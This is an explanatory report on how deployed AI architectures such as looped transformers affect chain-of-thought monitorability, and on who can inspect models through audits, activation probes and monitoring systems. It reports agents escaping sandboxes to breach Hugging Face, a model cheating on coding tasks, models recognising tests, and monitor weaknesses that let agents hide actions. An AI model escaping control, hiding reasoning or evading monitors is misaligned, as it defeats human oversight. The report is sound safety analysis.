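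Mixture-of-experts layers save computation because the model uses only a few of its feed-forward parts for each token. Google's February 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 describes that commercial model as a mixture-of-experts transformer but doesn't give its size. Reports on open-weight models do give sizes, and they show how small the share of the model used for each token has become.

| Model | Released | Total weights | Weights used per token | Share |
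|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B (Mistral) | December 2023 | 47 billion | 13 billion | 28% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-Next (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 80 billion | 3 billion | 3.8% |

Some developers have replaced most attention layers with recurrent ones. Jamba, which AI21 Labs released in March 2024, has one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. Qwen3-Next uses attention in a quarter of its layers and a recurrent method in the rest. These hybrids run faster on long texts because a recurrent layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier text.

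The Chinese company MiniMax replaced most of the standard attention in one model, then returned to it. Its MiniMax-01 model of January 2025 used standard attention in only one of every eight layers, but its M2 model of October 2025 used it in all of them. The company's engineers explained that the alternative, which needs less computation, had done worse on multi-step reasoning in larger models and had less mature software. The argument from entrenchment predicts the software problem, but the reasoning problem is a weakness of the design that better software would not necessarily fix.

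Architectures therefore still change after wide deployment, but deployment seems to favour changes that make a model cheaper to serve and still let it run on existing machines. None of these changes was meant to make models easier to interpret.

A chip that could run only transformers would tie companies more tightly to that architecture. The American start-up Etched announced one, called Sohu, in June 2024, but the announcement doesn't show that any widely used product depends on it. The chips that companies are known to use in large numbers are more flexible. For example, the Transformer Engine in Nvidia's H100 speeds up low-precision arithmetic, and other kinds of network can use it too.

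### Running the same layers twice

Recurrent depth, the design that brought this subject into the news in 2026, also keeps most of the transformer. If a model with 100 layers runs them all twice before it writes each token, the activations pass through 200 layers of computation, but the company stores the weights of only 100. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, such a model might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers while needing less memory.

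If each layer had 5 billion one-byte weights, the looped model would need 500 gigabytes for its weights and the ordinary 200-layer model would need 1,000. Both would do the same number of multiplications, so looping reduces the memory needed for weights but not the computation.

Some small open models already run their layers more than once. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times by default, for an effective depth of 192. Experiments show that many interpretability methods still work on such models, though often only after researchers check each pass separately.

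The worry about deployed models is more about their written chain of thought. A model writes down intermediate results because it can do only a limited amount of computation per token. A model that can do more steps of computation per token needs to write less, so an overseer who reads the text sees fewer of the steps.

### What OpenAI has said about Astra

This worry centres on GPT-6 Astra, a commercial model that OpenAI began releasing on 3 September 2026. Two days earlier, the technology publication The Information had reported that the model used recurrent depth, citing an unnamed source "with knowledge of Astra's development". *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) summarises the report. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning that a model carries out in its activations, in a form people cannot reliably follow. According to *How concerned should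 we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information likened Astra's design to that of Huginn, the open model that repeats only its middle layers.

OpenAI disputed the reporting, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable*. The article doesn't make clear whether the company objected to the claim about the technique, the claim that the technique made the model's thinking less transparent, or both. OpenAI also denied that Astra's thinking had moved into a hidden layer. It said the model writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional.

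Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was more specific, writing that the computation depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny using recurrence, and that OpenAI referred further questions back to his post. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, for example, the statement would be true of both a 100-layer model that ran twice and an ordinary model with 150 layers. It therefore doesn't settle whether the models use a loop, but it suggests that any loop is short.

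Depth per token is also an incomplete measure of hidden reasoning. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read only what lower layers computed for earlier tokens, so a chain of hidden steps can't be longer than the number of layers. Some looped designs let the first pass on a new token read results from the last pass on the previous one. A hidden chain can then continue across tokens and grow much longer than the depth per token. Pachocki's figure doesn't show whether Astra allows this.

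OpenAI has since confirmed that Astra is harder to monitor, whatever the cause. Understanding AI quotes the system card, the safety document released with it, as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". Pachocki told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to Axios. Outside accounts still differ on the architecture. Understanding AI treats recurrent depth in Astra as fact, whereas an October research paper, described below, calls it speculation.

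Understanding AI also cites an independent test of completing a reasoning task without a chain of thought, in which Astra's odds of success were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable succeeded on 20% of a set of tasks (odds of 0.25), Astra would succeed on about 68% (odds of 2.15). The gap is large, but a more capable model might show a similar gap without any loop.

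### OpenAI's study of what lowers monitorability

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, tries to separate four of the causes: pretraining (the early stage in which a model learns to predict text), architecture, reinforcement learning, and training on data written by other models. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that the study covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra.

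The researchers measured monitorability indirectly, using two proxies. The main one is no-chain-of-thought (no-CoT) capability, meaning how well a model reasons without writing intermediate steps. A model that needs those steps to solve a problem has to write down at least some of its reasoning, while a model that doesn't need them can leave its reasoning out. The other proxy is how much a model can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-written data can increase this control.

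Models' capability without a chain of thought improved with lower perplexity in the pretrained model and with some architectural changes. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki puts log perplexity at about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the company's latest models. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model assigns to the correct next token has risen from about 40% to more than 45%.

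These two results suggest different remedies. If better prediction alone lets a model reason without writing, an unchanged transformer would also become harder to monitor as it improved, and banning loops would only slow the decline. If architecture contributes separately, developers can avoid part of the loss by choosing another design. OpenAI found both effects, but its summary refers to "some architectural changes" without naming them or stating how much they contribute, so it doesn't show whether a loop made Astra harder to monitor.

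The company calls both proxies imperfect. It nevertheless concludes that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models grow more intelligent.

### Testing loops on their own

An independent experiment isolates the effect of looping better, though in much smaller models. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, ran two Ouro models with four, six or eight loops, keeping each model's weights the same. They gave the models questions with and without a hint and had another language model check whether the chain of thought revealed that the hint had determined the answer.

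Some answers would have been right without the hint, so they scored the checker only against the share of right answers that the hint must have caused:

score = share of right answers that the checker flags ÷ share that the hint must have caused

Suppose a model gets a question right 80% of the time with the hint and 40% of the time without it. The hint must have caused at least half of the right answers. If the checker flags 30% of the right answers, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%. Scores are capped at 100%.

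In a stress test that pressured the models not to reveal the hint, going from four loops to eight lowered the smaller Ouro model's monitorability score on three of the eight tasks. The score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic, from 40.8% to 23.6% on science and from 54.4% to 43.6% on engineering. Scores on the other five tasks were fairly stable. The models' success on the questions did not explain the declines, since changes in success were almost uncorrelated with changes in monitorability (−0.126).

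Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth, and found no evidence that the looped models were systematically less monitorable. This comparison is noisier because the models also differed in training data and methods. Both findings can be true if extra loops can hide some reasoning but looping doesn't necessarily do so. The eight-loop result came from running Ouro at twice its default number of loops. It is a reason to watch how many loops developers add, but it can't be used to estimate the effect in a model as large as Astra.

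Raschka attributes this to capability and doubts that the loop had anything to do with it. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes that it has to go back and correct, so it needs less text. A Chinese translation of his essay, 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, includes his example from the GPT-5.6 family. Luna needs 80% more tokens than Sol to perform about as well, yet nobody calls Sol less interpretable. OpenAI's November study, published after he wrote this, supports him on capability but also found that some architectural changes matter. His example also concerns the length of the text, and a short chain of thought can still contain the step an overseer needs to see.

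### The dispute over a fragile safeguard

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had warned of this more than a year earlier in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They argued that models which think in human language give overseers a rare chance to look for an intent to misbehave, though they accepted that the method misses some misbehaviour. Because monitorability "may be fragile", they asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. Pachocki co-wrote the paper, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. OpenAI took up the same worry in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which mentions changes in training procedures, data and scale as possible threats.

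After the report on Astra, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The size of the step hardly matters to some critics because, Hashim explains, they want a norm against giving up any monitorability for performance, and such a norm is hard to maintain once a leading company has broken it. Others fear that a company that benefits from a little looping has a reason to try more.

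Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, two of the 2025 paper's lead authors, were working at OpenAI during this debate. The company dismissed them and a colleague, Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. In an open letter that month, the three wrote that "the monitorability of frontier models is degrading". They argued that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability as long as they rely on it for safety.

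Understanding AI reports that the three researchers link their dismissal to concerns they had raised about monitorability. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this account. The technical question doesn't depend on who is right, and the two sides agree on it more than the dispute suggests. Korbak and Pachocki both co-authored the November study, to which Korbak contributed while at OpenAI.

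They disagree mainly about what to do next. The letter asks companies to refrain from changes that make models harder to monitor. Pachocki says that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*), and he maintains that the company has not gone far toward making them less so. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay he published three days after Astra's release began, he called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

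He later proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Companies would not cross a limit until their ability to monitor models reached a set milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. This partly meets the letter's demand, but it depends on rival companies agreeing, whereas the letter asks OpenAI to hold back as well.

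### Restoring monitorability by training

The loss may be partly reversible. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its answer. For each question the model writes several chains, each followed by an answer. The program then checks how much more likely an answer is after its own chain than after the others. Leaving out an adjustment for length, the reward is

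log p(answer | its own chain) − log(average of p(answer | chain) over all the chains)

If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.2 after the only other chain, the average is 0.5 and the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If the probability is 0.8 after both, the reward is 0, because a reader learns nothing about the answer from knowing which chain the model wrote. A further term penalises the model for changing which answers follow from a given chain, which discourages it from giving the words a private meaning.

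They first trained the open model gpt-oss-120b to write shorter chains of thought, as a company might do to save money. Another model rated the chains for completeness and clarity on a scale of 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.794 to 3.480. The new training stage recovered 56.3% of this loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. It worked less well on material further from its training data, recovering 42.4% on a broad set of exam questions and 23.6% on competition mathematics.

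In another test, a smaller model had learned to cheat on programming tasks, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught only 1.4% of the cheating. After the new training, the model cheated on 26.6% of the tasks instead of 86.3%. The monitor caught 37.4% of the remaining cheating, with false alarms on 3.9% of honest solutions.

The method needs no labelled examples of bad behaviour and no monitor during training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in a shorter account with the same title, emphasise that it therefore avoids training the model against the monitor. In all of these experiments, however, the loss was caused by training rather than architecture. A model that can solve a problem within a single token's computation might learn to write an informative chain without needing it. But Anwar and colleagues report that their training made the reasoning matter more for the final answer in models that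 nobody had deliberately degraded. Trying the same training on Ouro at four and eight loops would test whether it also offsets a change in architecture.

### How a cheap design could become entrenched

If The Information's report is right and the loop contributed to the decline, abandoning part of an established design made Astra harder to oversee. A company that had stayed with the older transformer would have kept more of the reasoning in text. That counts against the idea that entrenchment is the main danger, but this is one case, the architecture is unconfirmed, and the decline has at least one other plausible cause.

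The loop may also be a result of deployment. Hashim says its commercial value is getting more performance out of a smaller, cheaper model, and saving memory is worth more to a company with more customers. Making a model easier to monitor can raise costs. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI found earlier that a fairly small model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a stronger model with a short one. The small model is easier to monitor but needs more computation, which becomes expensive over millions of requests. The cost of serving customers can therefore affect which model a company builds next.

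A looped transformer would also be easy for other companies to adopt, because it uses the same chips and much of the same software. Dropping the loop later would be harder. In the example above, a company that wanted to keep 200 layers of computation without the loop would have to train 100 more layers and provide another 500 gigabytes of memory for every copy of the model. If it instead ran the existing layers only once, the model would probably be weaker.

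Expectations could speed up the adoption of looped models, because rivals who believe that a loop explains Astra's performance have a reason to copy it, whether or not they are right. Pachocki said he wanted to avoid a race towards unmonitorable models set off by confused reporting, according to 华尔街见闻. OpenAI has already released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. An agreement to limit hidden computation would disrupt companies least while few products depend on it. To check compliance, someone outside the company would need to know how many times a model runs its layers and what each pass can read from earlier tokens.

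## Who can inspect a deployed model, and what inspection has achieved

Only the developer's staff can check such details in a closed model, unless the company gives someone else access. How hard it is for outsiders to get access depends heavily on who they are and on what the company or the law allows.

### What different people can see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues distinguish three kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations and the gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would alter its output. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

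Audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, which Casper and colleagues consider insufficient. An auditor who finds nothing wrong may not have tried the right prompt. With the weights, the auditor can use gradients to search for failures, look for internal signs of a problem, or fine-tune the model to see whether a suppressed ability returns.

| Who | Closed model | Open-weight model |
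|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, activations, training data and, within privacy limits, customers' inputs | The same, except for inputs to copies that others run |
| Outside auditor | Outputs, plus whatever the company agrees to show | Weights and activations |
| Business customer | Outputs, tool use and its own logs | Weights and activations, if it runs the model itself |
| Regulator | Outputs, plus whatever the law lets it demand | Weights and activations |

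A business customer of a closed model generally has to trust the provider to monitor the activations, as *Rogue AI agents* points out. A regulator may be able to demand more access. Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request access to a general-purpose model through a query interface or further technical means, including source code. A query interface would give the Commission little more than a customer has. Further technical means could include access to activations, but the Commission would still need staff who know how to use them.

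With open weights, customers can run the model on their own machines and fit probes to it, as *Rogue AI agents* does. But some open models are too large for many people to run. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the open model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, just loading it would take 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Open weights also don't reveal the training data.

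For closed models, Henry suggests running a smaller open model on the same inputs and inspecting that model instead. The matching features in Pythia and Mamba make this more plausible, but inspecting the substitute can't reveal a plan that only the closed model has formed.

### Outside evaluators in 2025 and 2026

Some companies have since given evaluators more than black-box access. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, studied the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. When they removed passages identifying the situation as a possible test, the model's rate of covert actions rose, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. Ordinary customers could not have run this experiment, because OpenAI does not show them the raw reasoning.

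CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a 2026 pilot in which METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit safety organisations, each placed a researcher inside OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in the company's monitoring of its own agents, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for outside-the-box access, since someone who could only query a model would have had little chance of finding a flaw in the software around it.

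The pilot also used physical safeguards of the kind that Casper and colleagues recommend. OpenAI staff accompanied the visitors, who worked on company devices that never left the building. AI companies worry that evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, and these safeguards make it easier to admit evaluators.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought. They could not query the main model involved, according to a passage Henry quotes from the report, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not either. Henry found no mention of activations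 or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. OpenAI's summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes reviewing chains of thought, actions and outputs.

This kind of access depends on the company's consent. OpenAI could redact non-public information from METR's report, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards among the questions the agreement excluded. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. For the pilot, METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators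 had not verified this.

Even invited investigators need a large budget. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models, largely because there were too many long transcripts for people to read. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR now wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data.

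### The cost of reading activations in service

A developer has full access to its own model, but reading the activations while the model serves customers takes extra work. Serving software uses each layer's activations to compute the next layer's, then reuses the memory, keeping only the attention keys and values that later tokens need. To read the residual stream, engineers must add code that copies the activations out or runs a probe on them before they are overwritten. That code must not slow a system that handles many customers at once and may split one model across several chips.

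The largest Llama 2 model gives an idea of the quantities. Its stream holds 8,192 numbers for each token at each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, a copy takes

one layer: 8,192 × 2 bytes ≈ 16 kilobytes per token

all layers: 80 × 16 kilobytes ≈ 1.3 megabytes per token

For a text of 4,096 tokens, this comes to 67 megabytes for one layer and 5.4 gigabytes for all layers, about four times the size of the attention lists. A service processing a billion tokens a day would collect about 16 terabytes daily from a single layer.

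A probe doesn't need this storage. It can score each token as the model computes the activations, update a running total and then discard the activations. A simple linear probe on Llama 2 takes 8,192 multiplications per token, while the model performs about 70 billion. The probe adds very little arithmetic, and most of the work is in writing the code and moving the data.

Investigators also don't need stored activations to study an incident afterwards. If they have the weights and a complete transcript, they can regenerate the activations by running the text through the model again. OpenAI says it quarantined the model in the Hugging Face incident, so the obstacle to examining its activations was probably permission more than missing recordings.

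Published figures for the overhead of monitoring either leave out part of the work of reading a model or include other work as well. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that its probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the same inputs. This counts only the probes, on the grounds that the model produces the activations anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation used by the models it monitors. That figure includes the AI systems that investigate suspicious activity, which probably account for most of it.

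Extra computation can also give a probe more relevant information. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes prompted probing, in which the monitored model first receives a description of what the monitor is meant to detect, and the probe reads the resulting activations. Processing the added text uses up part of the computation that probing saves.

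### Probes on Gemini

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks before Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them. They trained probes on activations from one middle layer, using harmful requests, harmless security questions and samples of ordinary traffic. Detection was difficult because the training examples were short, while customers can send inputs of up to about a million tokens, such as entire codebases.

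The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose 20 tokens of a harmful request score 5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average is above 0. The average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt, so the probe detects the request, but it falls to −0.99 in a 10,000-token prompt, so the probe misses it.

Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution, but a long input has many more tokens that could set off a false alarm. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues selected a design that computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

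| Detector | Short attacks missed | Very long attacks missed | False alarms on ordinary very long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Selected probe, ten-token stretches | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

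Training on long inputs worked too, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The model's weights were the same throughout, so deployment alone can make an interpretability tool fail, because customers send inputs that the tool's designers did not train it on.

The selected probe still missed many attacks when the inputs changed in other ways. It missed 26% of attacks that built up over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. When another model had rewritten the attacks to disguise them, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

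When attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. The selected probe raised a false alarm on 0.7% of ordinary short requests. If 100 of a million requests were attacks, it would catch about 91 and wrongly flag about 7,000 others, so only about 1% of the requests it flagged would be attacks.

For this reason, Kramár and colleagues use the probe for the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones to a language model. A probe combined with Gemini 2.5 Flash in this way made fewer errors than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. The work informed the probes Google now runs in publicly available versions of Gemini.

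Anthropic has developed a similar system. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a newsletter about new research, it reads all of the model's layers instead of one, examines answers as well as requests, and is designed to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It did well when testers tried to get past it. The newsletter cautions that both companies' systems look for misuse by customers and don't address the possibility that a model learns to evade a probe during training.

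### OpenAI's first layer of monitoring

OpenAI uses probes to look for misconduct by the model itself. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, it described detectors that read the activations at every token a model writes and pass possible problems on to more expensive automated investigators. A fuller description followed on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* summarises the system's four layers:

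1. Probes look for worrying patterns in the activations. OpenAI sets them to catch as much as possible, which means accepting false alarms.
2. A language model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools.
3. An investigating agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence.
4. For sensitive work, a further investigation compares the transcripts with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

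OpenAI is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the second layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. Random sampling is much more likely to expose repeated misconduct than an isolated act. If the probes missed a single bad action, the sample would have a 5% chance of including it. If they missed 20, and each was sampled independently, the chance of including at least one would be 64%.

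Training runs for OpenAI's most advanced models and the internal traffic of Codex, its coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the second layer. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. OpenAI therefore now relies on monitors that read text and actions for some of the activities it watches most closely.

This makes it hard to credit the probes with the system's reported successes. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident, its monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before the actual breach. In September, they took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during a training run. Neither account attributes the detection to activations, and Diario TI notes that nobody outside OpenAI has published a validation of the replay. The probes may still prove useful as written reasoning becomes less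 informative. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a passage in which OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

Some business customers get a version of the monitoring. Where OpenAI supports it, the system can pause a conversation and alert the customer's security team, but flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers. The customer learns that something looked wrong but cannot see the activations or test the probe.

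### Turning Claude's activations into text

Anthropic's natural language autoencoders are meant for cases in which nobody knows what to look for and a probe is therefore of little use. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a written description. Another, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

activation h → written description → rebuilt activation ĥ

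Reinforcement learning trains the two together to bring ĥ as close to h as possible. A description that leaves out something important should lead to a poor reconstruction. But the reward measures how accurate the reconstruction is, not whether each statement in the description is true.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. In one test, the model learned that an engineer was about to shut it down and that it could blackmail him. It refused to do so on ethical grounds and wrote nothing about a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation. Anthropic compared the model's writing with these descriptions in 16 evaluations. In 10 of them, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time, but in most of the 16 it rarely wrote that it was being tested.

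A more convincing example comes from early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had classified the user as a native Russian speaker early in the prompt. Researchers guessed that the training data included English prompts paired with answers in other languages, and later found such data. The discovery gave them a way to check the descriptions, which they lacked in the blackmail test.

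In another trial, AI agents had to find out what was wrong with a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without the training data, agents that could use the descriptions identified the cause in just 12% of runs. Agents that could only talk to the model or use sparse autoencoders almost never did, so white-box access made a difference.

The descriptions often contain invented details. Their general themes were right about 64% of the time, but specific claims such as quotations and numbers were right only 24% of the time. According to a later issue of *AI Safety at the Frontier*, the results also depend on which layer researchers choose, and the verbaliser may write hundreds of tokens about a single activation. At 300 tokens each, describing every activation at one layer for a 1,000-token answer would produce 300,000 tokens, so the method suits an audit before release much better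 than continuous monitoring. The newsletter recommends using it to generate hypotheses for other methods to test.

Anthropic released the training code and trained autoencoders for two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. Outsiders can therefore test the method, but they cannot use it to check what Anthropic reported about Opus 4.6, because that requires access to Claude's activations.

### Why these tools help developers most

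Orgad and colleagues list several reasons why interpretability has had little practical effect so far. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring a useful application, and reviewers may dismiss an application as mere engineering. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8% of submitted papers had at least one reviewer complain about a lack of practical value. The field also has few agreed tests of success. When researchers compared ways of steering language models, prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods.

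People who want to apply interpretability methods face further obstacles. Much of the research deals with small models and simple tasks, so the results may not hold in a product. Most methods also need access to the model's weights. The tools require specialised software and detailed knowledge of the model's internals, which discourages people from using them when something simpler will do.

A company with a widely used model can overcome many of these obstacles. Kramár and colleagues studied a commercial model, trained their probes on samples of real traffic with personal details removed, and tested them on traffic from a different Google service. They could measure success objectively by comparing error rates and costs with those of a language model doing the same job. Product revenue helps pay for such work, and even a small reduction in monitoring costs is valuable when a company handles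 very many requests.

Incidents can also lead companies to spend more on monitoring. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI accepted monitoring costs that it might otherwise have considered too high. But the model mainly responsible was an internal research model, so even a company with no customers could have a similar incident and decide to spend more.

People outside the company gain much less. They can adapt published designs to open models, but they can't see the real traffic or the activations of the closed models that people use most. Commercial success funds better probes, but it also gives the company a reason to keep its traffic and activations private. Deployment has therefore probably made developers better able to inspect their own models and outsiders more dependent on what developers tell them.

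Casper and colleagues propose reducing this dependence without publishing weights. Auditors would run their analyses through a controlled interface and never hold a copy of the model. A company that already reads activations at every token has built part of the system this requires. It could run an auditor's probe and return only the scores, after checking that they revealed no customer data. The auditor would still need enough labelled examples to fit the probe, and a way to confirm that the company had run it on the model customers actually use.
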